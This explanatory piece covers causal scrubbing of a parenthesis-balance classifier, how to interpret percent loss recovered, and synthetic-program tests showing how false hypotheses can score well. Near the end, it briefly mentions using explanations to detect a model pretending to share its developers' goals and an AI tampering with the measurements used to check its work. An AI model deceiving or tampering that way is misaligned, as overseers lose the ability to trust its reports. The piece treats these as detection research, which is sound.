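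Each experiment used 2,000 scrubbed inputs. The standard errors of the losses below run from 0.03 to 0.07.

| Experiment | Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 give the equal-count result, and head 2.1 gives the depth result | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | 1a, but with the start-and-count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0's output at position 1 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
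| 2b | 2a, and head 0.0 encodes the open share along one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b, and head 2.1 reads a separate depth result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a, with the open share corrected for where head 0.0 really attends | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c | 3a, and three earlier components each supply the depth result | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
| 3d | 3a, and the sum of those three components supplies it | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
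| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

### A nearly correct feature scores almost as well

Experiments 1a and 1b cover only the last step, in which three heads write their results to position 0 and the model combines them with an AND. For each reference string in 1a, the algorithm runs heads 1.0 and 2.0 on two different random strings that have the same equal-count result as the reference. It runs head 2.1 on a string with the same depth result as the reference. All other direct contributions to the answer come from an unrelated string.

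This recovered 88% of the loss, but the scrubbed model was heavily biased towards "unbalanced". Its loss was 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

Strings such as `)()(` help explain the imbalance. This string has two parentheses of each kind, so under 1a it may replace a balanced string when the algorithm runs head 1.0 or 2.0. If those heads also respond to the closed parenthesis at the start, they will push the answer towards "unbalanced" when the correct label is "balanced".

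Experiment 1b forbids that swap by requiring agreement on the start-and-count test. The loss on balanced strings fell by half, to 0.65. The revision also permits new swaps, because `)()(` can now replace a string with unequal counts. If the heads responded less strongly to a bad first symbol than to unequal counts, the loss on unbalanced strings might have risen. It fell to 0.18, which is good evidence that heads 1.0 and 2.0 detect whether the first parenthesis is open.

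But a score of 88% would not have prompted anyone to look for this check. The researchers knew of it from their earlier work on the model, and they acknowledged that it would not have been clear from 1a alone that the hypothesis needed revising. The hypothesis in 1a has the wrong feature for two of its three heads, and correcting it raised the score by five points.

Causal scrubbing can detect a misnamed feature only if the dataset includes inputs on which the named feature and the true one differ. If the two features agree on every string in the dataset, they allow exactly the same swaps, so the score can't distinguish them. Redwood Research acknowledged that researchers using the method can also mistake a detector of one feature for a detector of another when the two are highly correlated. The penalty for naming the wrong feature depends on how often the two disagree in the data and how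 much those cases lower the score.

The start-and-count test may be another example. Few strings in the dataset pass it but fail the depth test, so nearly every string that passes is balanced. A hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 detect balance itself would therefore permit almost the same swaps as 1b, and would probably score about as well. Head 2.0's behaviour fits neither description, because on the rare unbalanced strings that pass the start-and-count test, it pushes towards "unbalanced" about half the time. The 93% score does not show this, so the researchers had to look at the head's output on those strings to find it.

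They also suggested finding such errors by running two causal scrubbing experiments that differ only in whether the algorithm scrubs a particular component, then checking which replacement inputs made performance worse. In 1a, this would have pointed to the strings that begin with `)`.

### Tracing the count back to head 0.0

Experiment 2a tests the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on the output of head 0.0 at position 1 and on whether the first symbol is open. The claim covers every route by which this information could reach them, including routes through the MLPs.

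The algorithm can now run different parts of the computation that feeds head 2.0 on different strings. Head 0.0's output comes from a string with the right start-and-count result. The embedding of the first symbol comes from another string, which only has to begin with the right symbol and can have unequal counts. Everything else that feeds head 2.0 comes from a random string. The algorithm does the same for head 1.0, using separately drawn strings.

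The loss rose from 0.30 to 0.55, and the score fell from 93% to 88%. Part of the fall is probably because the hypothesis leaves out head 1.1. The researchers had some early evidence that this head detects certain depth failures and copies the information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. This would also help explain why head 2.0 responds to strings that fail only the depth test.

The researchers took the 88% as evidence that the hypothesis is a reasonable approximation, but they also ran a control. They replaced head 0.0's output on these paths with its output on a random string, so the output contained no information about the reference string's count. The scrubbed model still recovered 84%.

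Most of the 88% therefore does not depend on the claim that 2a adds. Head 2.1 still receives a string with the correct depth result, and most random unbalanced strings fail the depth test somewhere, so that head alone can identify them. A fairer range for judging the new claim runs from 84%, where head 0.0's output is random, to 93%, where heads 1.0 and 2.0 each run on a single intact string. At 88%, experiment 2a covers less than half of that range. The induction experiments used a local baseline of this kind from the start. On the scale used here, a claim about one component can look well supported because other components account for most of the score.

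Experiment 2b goes further and specifies how head 0.0 encodes the share. When the current symbol is an open parenthesis, the head's attention hardly depends on whether the other symbols are open or closed, so its output is close to a plain average. The researchers worked out what each symbol contributes to this average. Contributions from open parentheses point in nearly the same direction wherever they occur, with a cosine similarity to their mean of at least 0.994 (1 means identical directions). Contributions from closed ones are just as uniform, and the two mean directions are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. If *h*₍ and *h*₎ are the two mean contributions, the head's output should be close to

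φ(*p*) = (2*p* − 1)(*h*₍ − *h*₎) / 2

This is zero when the counts are equal, and grows in one direction or the other as they diverge.

To test the formula, the researchers used the rewriting trick to split head 0.0's output into φ(*p*) and a remainder that could come from any string. The loss was 0.53, indistinguishable from 2a's 0.55. If the remainder had contained all the useful information, the loss should have risen to roughly the control's level, about 0.69. The result supports the formula, as do the near-perfect cosine similarities. It does not add support for the claim that head 0.0 computes *p*, because, as the researchers pointed out, an error in that claim would already have raised the loss in 2a.

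### Forty chances to fail

The other half of the explanation concerns head 2.1. Under the informal account, the earlier layers compute a depth result at each position, and head 2.1 combines these results by attending to any position that failed. Experiment 3a tests this by building head 2.1's input one position at a time. For each position *i*, the algorithm draws a new string that has the same depth result at *i* as the string it replaces. For a string of 40 parentheses, head 2.1's input therefore combines pieces from 40 different strings.

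The researchers added two restrictions. A replacement string had to be long enough to have a parenthesis at position *i*, which avoided odd cases such as an input with several end markers. They also allowed swaps between end markers only if the last parenthesis matched. They discovered that they needed this second rule by replacing one position at a time and looking for patterns in the high-loss inputs. The end marker's position carried information about the parenthesis before it.

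The score dropped to 77%, and the loss on balanced strings reached 3.61. Balanced strings make up 26% of the data, so they account for nearly all of the overall loss of 0.97. Overall accuracy was still 85%, but if nearly all the errors were on balanced strings, the scrubbed model misclassified more than half of those strings.

The test is severe because head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the strings that pass the depth test at a given position still leave a trace there that makes head 2.1 respond as if the test had failed. With 40 independent draws, the chance of at least one such trace is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. At a hypothetical rate of 5% per position, it is about 87%. A description that is right nearly all the time at each position can therefore fail on most strings. The scrubbed model rarely makes the opposite mistake, because an unbalanced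 string needs only one convincing failure and stray traces also push the answer toward "unbalanced".

The test is still fair, because the hypothesis implies that one can mix the positions freely. But the drop from 93% to 77% mostly reflects how often at least one of many draws goes wrong, so it is a poor measure of how wrong the description is at a typical position.

One source of stray traces was the assumption that head 0.0 attends only to its own position and those on its right. The head does mostly attend there, but it also puts some weight on the symbols before it. Experiment 3b replaces the open share at position *q* with an adjusted share:

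adjusted share = *b* × (open share before *q*) + (1 − *b*) × (open share from *q* on)

Here *b* is the total attention that head 0.0 gives to the earlier symbols. The researchers estimated it from the attention pattern for each position and string length, and it doesn't depend on the symbols themselves.

In the string `(((())`, the symbols from position 3 on are `(())`. Their open share is 0.5, so the string passes the original depth test at that position. Both earlier symbols are open, so with an illustrative *b* of 0.2, the adjusted share is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the string fails the adjusted test. Under 3a, the algorithm could use this string to fill position 3 of a balanced string, and head 2.1 might then receive evidence of imbalance. Experiment 3b rules out this swap.

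The adjustment doesn't lead to wrong answers about which strings are balanced, which would have made it a poor explanation. In a string of length *n* with equal numbers of open and close parentheses, the overall open share is 0.5. That share is a weighted average of the share before *q* and the share from *q* on, with a weight of (*q* − 1)/*n* on the earlier part. The estimated *b* is always smaller than that weight, so the adjusted share gives more weight to the later part and rises above 0.5 exactly when the later part's share does. The two depth tests therefore agree on every string with equal counts. They can disagree only on other strings, which the equal-count test already rules out as unbalanced.

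With the adjusted share, the loss fell from 0.97 to 0.68 and the score rose to 84%. The improvement came from balanced strings, as expected if the old hypothesis had let in stray evidence of imbalance. Separate evidence also supported the adjustment. Some strings end in an open parenthesis but consist mostly of closed ones. Their open share is 1 at the last position, yet head 2.1 gives no clear signal that they are unbalanced. The adjusted share there is much lower because head 0.0 spreads much of its attention over the earlier closed parentheses. The highest adjusted share in a string also predicts head 2.1's output much better than the highest original share does.

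When the researchers put the adjusted share into experiment 1b, however, the loss went from 0.30 to 0.33, which is within sampling error. The same correction had improved the result of the other test by seven points. In 1b, head 2.1 runs on one intact string, and the two versions of the depth test seldom disagree about a whole string in a way that affects the answer. The mistake showed up only when the hypothesis was specific enough for the algorithm to draw every position separately.

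### Better scores for a bad reason

Experiment 3a does not specify how the depth result reaches each position. In 3c, the researchers added the claim that it comes from three sources: the layer-0 attention heads and the MLPs in layers 0 and 1. The algorithm could then draw a separate string for each source at each position, all with the right depth result. It took the rest of the input at that position, the embedding and the output of the layer-1 attention heads, from a random string.

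The score rose from 77% to 84%, although adding a claim to a hypothesis normally lowers the score. The loss fell by 0.28, far more than sampling error would explain.

In 3d, the researchers tried a version between the two. They took all three sources from one string with the right depth result and drew only the rest from a random string. The score was 81%.

The extra draws diluted the stray evidence of imbalance. Head 2.1 reads the sum of everything earlier components have written at a position. In 3a, that whole sum comes from a single string, so head 2.1 receives all of any misleading signal in the string. In 3c, the sum combines pieces of four strings, so a misleading string supplies only one piece, and the others may outweigh it. The scrubbed model does better even though nobody has described the signal or explained its source. Redwood Research cites this experiment as a real case of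 a more general problem, in which drawing correlated terms independently reduces the variance of their sum.

The researchers did not accept either improvement as legitimate. A hypothesis that lets the algorithm draw the terms from separate strings, as long as each has the right depth result, also lets it draw them all from the same string. Using the same string reproduces experiment 3a, with its score of 77%. The researchers suggested letting an adversary require this choice.

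The result of experiment 3d also depended on how the algorithm sampled the layer-1 attention output, which the hypothesis treats as unimportant. The algorithm originally drew this output separately for each position. When the researchers instead took it from the same random string at every position, the loss got worse. They reported that this choice made little difference in their other experiments.

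Experiments 3b and 3c have almost identical losses, 0.68 and 0.69. The 3b revision corrected a mistake about what head 0.0 computes, and evidence from attention patterns and head outputs supports the correction. The 3c revision left that mistake in place and hid its effects. Someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer 3b, and might choose 3c because it makes more claims about the mechanism.

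### Putting the two halves together

The final experiment combines 2b's explanation of the count with 3b's explanation of the depth test. According to Redwood Research, a single run can combine up to 51 inputs: four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 (one for each position, including the markers), and one for everything else.

The loss was 1.22. This is 72% of the loss recovered, but it is still higher than the loss from giving every string the same well-chosen probability of being balanced. Accuracy fell to 82%.

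The researchers noted that the errors roughly add up, since 0.53 and 0.68 make 1.21. But both figures include the 0.30 lost in experiment 1b, whose claims they share. Beyond that 0.30, the account of the count adds 0.23 and the account of the depth test adds 0.38. If these were independent, the combined loss would be about 0.91. The actual figure is 0.31 higher, so the two sets of errors make each other worse. This may be because, when only one half of the explanation is scrubbed in detail, strong and correct signals from the other half can sometimes outweigh the scrubbed half's mistakes. In the induction experiments, the errors overlapped instead.

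Redwood Research judged the claims reasonably but not completely accurate, and concluded that the hypothesis missed some pathways or got some features slightly wrong. The researchers also found that how well they felt they understood the model did not reliably predict the score. Some changes they expected to help made little difference, while small inaccuracies in head 2.1's input lowered the score a lot.

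The combined hypothesis is also less complete than the informal account. It traces the count back to head 0.0 and specifies the direction that encodes it, but for the depth test it specifies only that the result is present at each position when head 2.1 reads it. In Experiment 3c, the researchers tried to identify which components put the result there, but they left that claim out of the final version. They also did not test how head 0.0 produces its averages or which MLP neurons turn a share into a yes or a no, although causal scrubbing could have tested both.

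## What the percentage of loss recovered means

The final explanation of the parenthesis checker recovered 72% of the loss, and the highest-scoring explanation of the induction heads recovered 91%. These percentages aren't comparable because the researchers measured them from different zero points, so the higher one doesn't show that they understood the induction heads better.

The presentation makes this easy to miss. In the main post, Redwood Research summarised both studies as shares of performance recovered, and gave the zero point for the parenthesis checker only in a footnote. In the induction post, it referred readers to a formal definition based on shuffled labels, but used the loss with resampled induction heads as the zero point for every score.

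### Two different zeros

For the parenthesis checker, 0% recovered is a loss of 4.30, measured after shuffling the labels. For induction, it is 0.213, the language model's loss when only two of its sixteen attention heads run on the wrong text. One percentage point is therefore a change in loss of about 0.043 for the parenthesis checker and about 0.0005 for induction, roughly an eightyfold difference.

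Suppose, for illustration, that shuffling the language model's predictions gave a loss of 5, and that this loss counted as 0% recovered. The standard account of induction would then score 99.3% instead of 35%, and the best-scoring revision 99.9% instead of 91%. Even feeding the induction heads the wrong text would score 98.9% instead of 0%. Most of the model's performance on these tokens comes from parts other than the induction heads, so a zero point that breaks the whole model would put all these scores close to 100% and make the differences between them hard to see.

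Redwood used shuffled labels to set the zero point for the parenthesis checker. The researchers wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes. Someone with no explanation could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and scrubbing that hypothesis amounts to shuffling the labels. The zero point therefore comes from the same procedure as every other score.

The drawback is that shuffled loss depends heavily on how confident the model is. If the parenthesis checker's loss on each wrong answer were twice as high, the shuffled loss would be 8.6, and a scrubbed loss of 0.57 would count as 93% of loss recovered instead of 87%, although the explanation would be no better.

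Changing the zero point never changes the order of two hypotheses about the same model and data, because the score is a linear function of the scrubbed loss. The researchers could therefore use the score to choose between revisions, subject to the specificity and sampling problems they had already encountered. They wrote that the scores in the parenthesis results were only better or worse than one another, not obviously good or bad, so it is misleading to read 72% as a mark out of 100.

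### Worse than a constant guess

One of the researchers later pointed out, in a comment on the parenthesis post, that the final explanation does worse than "a rock", meaning a model that ignores its input. About 26% of the test strings are balanced. A constant predictor that gives every string a 26% probability of being balanced has a loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

The final explanation has a loss of 1.22, which scores 72% on the published scale. The constant predictor would score (4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 87%, on the same scale. If the constant predictor's loss is set as 0% instead, the explanation scores (0.573 − 1.22) / (0.573 − 0.0003), or about −113%.

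Other experiments in the study look different on this scale too.

| What the algorithm scrubbed | Loss | Score with shuffled labels as 0% | Score with constant predictor as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only, with the start-and-count test (1b) | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Last step only, with the equal-count test (1a) | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| Last step, plus the source of the count (2b) | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
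| Nothing: a constant predictor | 0.573 | 87% | 0% |
| Last step, plus adjusted depth results at each position (3b) | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| Last step, plus original depth results at each position (3a) | 0.97 | 77% | −69% |
| Both halves together (4) | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

Only experiment 1b clearly beats the constant predictor. Experiments 1a and 2b are slightly ahead of it, by little more than one standard error. The published scores for the six experiments span 21 points, while the rescaled scores span 161. Correcting the start-and-count feature raises the published score by five points and the rescaled score by 39.

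The final explanation looks better when measured by accuracy. The scrubbed model classifies 82% of the strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" gets 74%. The scrubbed model still has a higher loss than the constant predictor because it is so confident when it is wrong. If its correct answers add almost nothing to the loss, its errors must have an average loss of about 1.22 / 0.18, or 6.8, which corresponds to giving the true label a probability of about 0.1%. The constant predictor's loss on a single string is never more than 1.35.

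### Should confidence count against the explanation?

The researcher who raised the comparison still thought the explanation was quite meaningful. Resampled activations keep their usual spread, so the model still makes confident predictions even when resampling has mixed up the information behind them. The researcher predicted that the scrubbed model would do much better than a constant guess if a simple linear adjustment were trained to turn its outputs into better probabilities.

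The published accuracy allows a rough check. Suppose we keep only the scrubbed model's yes-or-no answers and give each one a probability of 82%. The loss is then

−(0.82 × ln 0.82 + 0.18 × ln 0.18) ≈ 0.47

This is better than 0.573, so the scrubbed model does retain information about which strings are balanced, but it is only 18% of the way from the constant predictor to the original model. An adjustment that also used the differences in confidence between answers might do much better, though the published figures don't show by how much. For experiment 1b, the same calculation leaves the loss unchanged at 0.30. Overconfidence seems to be a problem mainly for the more detailed hypotheses, whose errors accumulate in a model that cannot detect them.

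Recalibration also changes what the score measures. The researchers set out to explain a loss of 0.0003, which the model could only reach by being both right and justifiably confident. A recalibrated score would measure how much information about the answer survives scrubbing. That is reasonable to want to know, but an explanation could score well without accounting for the model's near-perfect performance.

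Tao Lin, a co-author of both of Redwood Research's results posts, was not persuaded. Lin didn't object to evaluating models in ways that make them worse than rocks, but thought researchers shouldn't expect others to care about the resulting numbers without "very extensive justification". Lin thought this had to include adversarial tests, in which someone looks for permitted replacements that break the explanation. The researcher who had made the rock comparison conceded that the comparison probably belonged in the original table.

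Another defense of the low score draws on a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), a study that tested the method on synthetic programs. The commenter suggested thinking of causal scrubbing as a way to compute a prediction that a hypothesis makes. On this view, the constant predictor is the wrong comparison because it predicts labels and makes no claim about the network, while the hypothesis predicts how well a particular network will perform.

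This answers the objection that a rock explains the model better, but the hypothesis still predicts the network's performance badly. It implies a loss of 1.22 and errors on 18% of the strings, when the network actually gets about one in ten thousand wrong. Even a close match would not have shown that the hypothesis was right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

### How high is high enough?

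In 2023, a few months after publication, Shlegeris commented on the main Redwood Research post that the biggest regret about the project was having thought the meaning of these numbers was clear. Shlegeris now couldn't say whether they showed that the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors. The comment credits Lin and others with pressing this point.

Shlegeris described the scores for the two studies as "numbers like 20% and 50%", but the published joint scores for induction ranged from 35% to 91%, and the complete explanation of the parenthesis checker scored 72%. Shlegeris didn't give a source for the lower numbers, so they may be loose recollections or come from other versions of the experiments. The difference matters somewhat because part of the argument was that the scores were so low.

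Shlegeris wrote that a result such as 95% would have created sympathy for the view that an explanation was basically correct. No hypothesis in either study reached that level as a whole. Individual parts of the induction hypotheses scored as high as 98% when tested alone, but the best joint score was 91%, for a hypothesis that left half of the first layer unscrubbed. The meaning of 95% also depends on which loss counts as 0%. For the parenthesis checker, 95% on the published scale corresponds to a loss of about 0.215. If the constant predictor's loss counts as 0% instead, the same loss scores only 63%, and reaching 95% would take a published score of 99.3%.

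Redwood had already acknowledged a related inconsistency in the main post. If a component encodes a continuous quantity, the method won't replace an activation that represents 0.50 with one that represents 0.51. Yet the researchers were willing to accept hypotheses that didn't fully preserve performance, and they had no rule for how large a drop to allow.

A score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of wrong explanations that have the same structure. A score of 88% would be impressive if explanations that assigned the same jobs to randomly chosen heads usually scored 20%, but not if they usually scored 85%. The parenthesis study includes one such comparison, the control for experiment 2a, which still recovered 84% with a random count.

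Shlegeris concluded that researchers should treat the explanations as partially correct. They would then need a way to measure partial correctness and weigh it against other things they want from an explanation. In November 2022, when the first scores came in, Shlegeris considered the explanations seriously and problematically incomplete. By the time of the comment, Shlegeris was less sure, and thought the explanations might be good enough for AI alignment work or so incomplete that they were basically useless for it.

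### Judging explanations by their use

To address this, Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what they let people do, such as construct inputs that fool the model or tell when it is using one mechanism rather than another. Researchers would still use the causal scrubbing score as a target when searching for explanations, but would judge the project by whether the results helped with such a task. Shlegeris compared this to the way developers train language models to predict web text but evaluate them largely on whether they can write plausible continuations.

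The parenthesis checker would suit such a test, since it does worse on tricky strings than on random ones. An accurate explanation should help someone predict which strings the model will get wrong. The researchers suggested that estimating head 0.0's attention position by position, instead of treating it as a simple average, might help with this. The estimates would make the explanation harder to read, but someone looking for the model's mistakes might accept that.

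How complete an explanation has to be also depends on what it is used for. Redwood Research noted in the main post that mistaking a detector of one feature for a detector of a closely correlated one may matter more or less depending on the reliability needed. For example, a rough account of head 2.0 might be enough to predict its behaviour on ordinary strings but useless for finding the rare strings on which the two features differ.

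Some of the uses Redwood had in mind don't require a person to understand the explanation. One was to search for explanations of why a trusted weak model and an untrusted strong model take similar actions, then use the structure of those explanations to detect whether the strong model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. The percentage of loss recovered wouldn't show whether an explanation was good enough for that. One would have to test the method on models already known to be deceptive or honest.

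In a later review of the same post, Shlegeris still called the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin", but no longer wanted to use it even as an intermediate target. Shlegeris now thought that very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples were infeasible, which made measuring faithfulness much less important. Shlegeris recommended that people who work with model internals instead test their techniques directly on practical problems, such as weak-to-strong generalisation (getting good performance from a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels) and detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements that people use to check its work.

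*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues, includes a similar appeal to Nanda to favour immediately useful work, on the grounds that a field is healthier when it can evaluate results in simple ways. The objection was to extending mediocre results to bigger models or more complicated behaviours, not to work that tries to establish the more ambitious hopes for interpretability.

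Practical tests need baselines too. If an explanation helps someone find strings that fool the parenthesis checker, its value depends on how quickly they could have found such strings by random search or by training another network to look for them. Success would also show only that the explanation is right about what the task depends on. Someone who knows that head 0.0 attends to the wrong places could find many misclassified strings and still be entirely mistaken about how the MLPs use its output.

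## Tests on synthetic programs whose workings are known

An explanation of a trained network can't be checked against a known answer, so it is hard to tell how far to trust its causal scrubbing score. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (March 2023), Scheurer and colleagues avoided this problem by running causal scrubbing on small programs they had written themselves. Redwood Research gave them its code and computing resources for the study.

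Causal scrubbing works on any computational graph, so the researchers could test it on a hand-written program instead of a trained network. They wrote a program for a simple task, such as adding up a list of numbers, and a true hypothesis that copied the program node for node. They then altered this hypothesis to make a false one, scrubbed the program under each, and compared the losses. If the false hypothesis gave as good a loss as the true one, they could tell that the method had failed to rule it out, whereas on a trained network the same result would have looked like a success.

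This design can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. Scheurer and colleagues made no claim about how often their cases occur in trained networks. Someone who writes both the program and the false hypothesis can make them fit each other, and training may rarely produce such a fit. Published explanations of trained networks have more often had the opposite problem of failing the test. For example, the circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which come from networks trained to have few connections, did not fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing.

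The researchers called their examples somewhat artificial and asked for tests on more realistic models. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) later built somewhat more realistic ones. They trained transformers to follow a chosen algorithm internally and prevented nodes outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. They then used these networks, whose circuits are known, to evaluate methods for finding circuits.

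### Adding four digits in different orders

The first experiment tested whether the loss rises as a hypothesis gets worse. The program adds four digits in a fixed order, ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. On [4, 9, 6, 1], its three nodes hold 13, 19 and 20. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of adding the digits. They drew the digits at random from 0 to 9, scrubbed the program 10,000 times under each hypothesis, and measured the mean squared error.

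Suppose a hypothesis gives the order as ((*a* + *c*) + *b*) + *d*, so that the first node would hold *a* + *c*, which is 10 in this example. The algorithm may then take that node's value from any other input where *a* + *c* is 10, such as [7, 2, 3, 5]. But the node actually holds *a* + *b*, so its value drops from 13 to 9. If nothing else changed, the total would be 4 too low.

The true hypothesis had a loss of 0, and shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2. Exchanging *a* and *b* made no difference, as expected, because *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. Other changes to the order raised the loss, and it rose further when more of the hypothesized calculation was wrong. Hypotheses that differed only in the order of the first two digits had nearly the same loss.

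All 24 orders give the same total on every input, so causal scrubbing was distinguishing between procedures with identical outputs. It could do this because each hypothesis included a separate claim about each partial sum. The test was also easy in one respect. The program never makes a mistake, so its original loss is 0 and a bad replacement can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged.

### Different calculations with the same answers

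The next program takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/*x* is less than 1/*y*. The hypothesis has a single node, which checks whether *x* is greater than *y*. For positive numbers the two checks always agree, but the hypothesis leaves out the reciprocals that the program computes. This hypothesis had a loss of 0, the same as the true hypothesis, while random labels gave 0.49.

As with the vague hypothesis about the toy model, the algorithm may replace the whole input with any other that has the same answer, such as (7, 3) with (5, 2). It never combines the program's two reciprocals from different inputs, so it doesn't test how the program reaches its answer.

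Two procedures are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input considered. Quicksort and merge sort, for example, are extensionally equivalent because both sort a list, though in different ways. Causal scrubbing checks each node of an interpretation only up to extensional equivalence. If an interpretation represents sorting as a single node, a perfect score doesn't show which sorting algorithm the network uses.

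Redwood had already acknowledged this limit. A commenter on the study thought researchers could deal with it by carefully recording which parts of the network each claim covered. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that a more specific hypothesis would solve the problem. They worried that people easily overlook the problem when there is one obvious way to do a task, and read "this part sorts the list" as a claim about how the part sorts it.

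In the comments, Shlegeris added the qualification that causal scrubbing can distinguish quicksort from merge sort if the hypothesis splits the algorithm into several nodes. The list [3, 1, 4, 2] shows how this could work. Quicksort might pick the first element, 3, and separate the smaller elements, 1 and 2, from the larger one, 4. Merge sort sorts the two halves into [1, 3] and [2, 4], then merges them.

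Suppose a network runs merge sort, but a hypothesis claims that the node holding the sorted first half of the list instead holds the elements smaller than the first one. On an input where those smaller elements are 1 and 2 and the sorted second half is [2, 4], causal scrubbing may replace the node's value with its value from [3, 4, 1, 2], which has the same smaller elements. That value is [3, 4], so the network merges [3, 4] with [2, 4] and returns [2, 3, 4, 4], which is wrong, and the loss rises.

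Splitting a hypothesis into more nodes does not always help. In the reciprocal example, a hypothesis could have one node that holds *x*, another that holds *y*, and a third that compares them, but the program's nodes hold 1/*x* and 1/*y*. Any two inputs with the same *x* also have the same 1/*x*, so every permitted swap leaves the program's values unchanged and the score stays perfect. More nodes expose a wrong algorithm only if its intermediate results group the inputs differently from how the program's do.

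Extensional equivalence also depends on the dataset. Another commenter pointed out that the two checks can disagree when one number is negative. If *x* is −1 and *y* is 2, 1/*x* is less than 1/*y*, but *x* is not greater than *y*. A hypothesis that is perfect on the test data can therefore give the wrong answer on other data. Scheurer and colleagues concluded that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

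Other interpretability methods have the same problem when several explanations fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this problem identifiability, and describes it as deeper than the false discoveries that researchers can catch by testing their methods on randomised networks.

### How errors cancel

In the reciprocal example, the hypothesis at least gives the right answer for every input in the dataset. The study's main finding is that causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that gives the wrong answers. This happens through cancellation, when replacements improve the model's performance on some inputs and worsen it equally on others, so the average loss doesn't change.

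The simplest case uses two bits. The correct label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The model always returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. All four inputs are equally common, and the loss is the absolute difference between the output and the label.

Under the hypothesis, only the second bit matters, so the algorithm may replace an input with any input that has the same second bit. For the input 00, it draws either 00 or 10. The model returns the first bit of the input it receives, so it returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.

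| Input | Correct label | Model's answer | Original error | Answer after scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the model worse on 00 and 10 and better on 01 and 11, but the average is 0.5 both before and after. In 10,000 samples, Scheurer and colleagues measured 0.50 for the original model and 0.51 for the scrubbed one, and attributed the difference to sampling noise.

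The researchers described this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the percentage is undefined. Random labels also have a loss of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero. The model does no better than chance on this task, so there is no performance to explain. They gave a second example to show that cancellation can also happen when a model does better than chance.

In that example, the input is a list of integers and the correct label is their sum. The last number is always 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the others range from 0 to 9. The model adds up the whole list and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number.

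The algorithm may therefore replace the last number with one from another input. For lists that begin with 4, 9 and 6, there are four equally likely cases:

| Real last number | Replacement | Correct sum | Scrubbed model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 18 | 22 | 4 |

In the second case, the replacement lowers the sum by 2, which exactly offsets the model's mistake. In the fourth, it raises the sum by 2 and doubles the error. The average loss is (2 + 0 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 2, the same as before scrubbing. Random labels have a loss of 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss, even though the last number affects every answer the model gives.

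The match depends partly on the choice of loss. With squared errors, the original loss would be 4 and the scrubbed loss (4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 6, so the false hypothesis would no longer get a perfect score. Squaring would not change the losses in the XOR example, though, because every error there is 0 or 1.

### Why a high loss leaves more room

Scheurer and colleagues found that cancellation is more likely when the original model has high loss. Changing the size of the mistake in the second example shows why.

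| Amount the model wrongly adds | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The hypothesis is equally wrong in all three rows, and scrubbing changes the model's answers by the same amounts in each. When the model makes no mistakes, every change to an answer adds to the loss. As the model's mistake grows, some changes happen to correct it, and these reductions in loss offset the increases from other changes.

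Log loss and absolute error are never negative, so replacements can lower the average loss by at most the original model's loss. Improvements on some inputs can therefore hide at most that much damage on others. The parenthesis checker's original loss was 0.0003, so this kind of cancellation could hardly have affected its scores. Experiment 3c instead got its better score by diluting damage that the scrubbing itself had caused.

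The induction experiments had much more room for cancellation. The original loss was about three times the range from 0% to 100%, so improvements on some tokens could in principle have hidden damage up to three times as large as that range. The real figure must be much smaller, because no model can predict web text perfectly. But such improvements do occur, as in the "Newport" example.

Scheurer and colleagues recommended caution with models that do poorly on the task, and suggested looking at the loss on individual inputs instead of relying on the average.

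### Comparing outputs input by input

One commenter asked whether it would help to take the absolute change in loss on each input before averaging, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for induction heads. Both of the study's false hypotheses would fail this test. In the XOR example, the loss changes by 1 in half of the scrubbed runs, so the average absolute change is 0.5. In the example with the added 2, the loss changes by 2 in half of the runs, so the average is 1.

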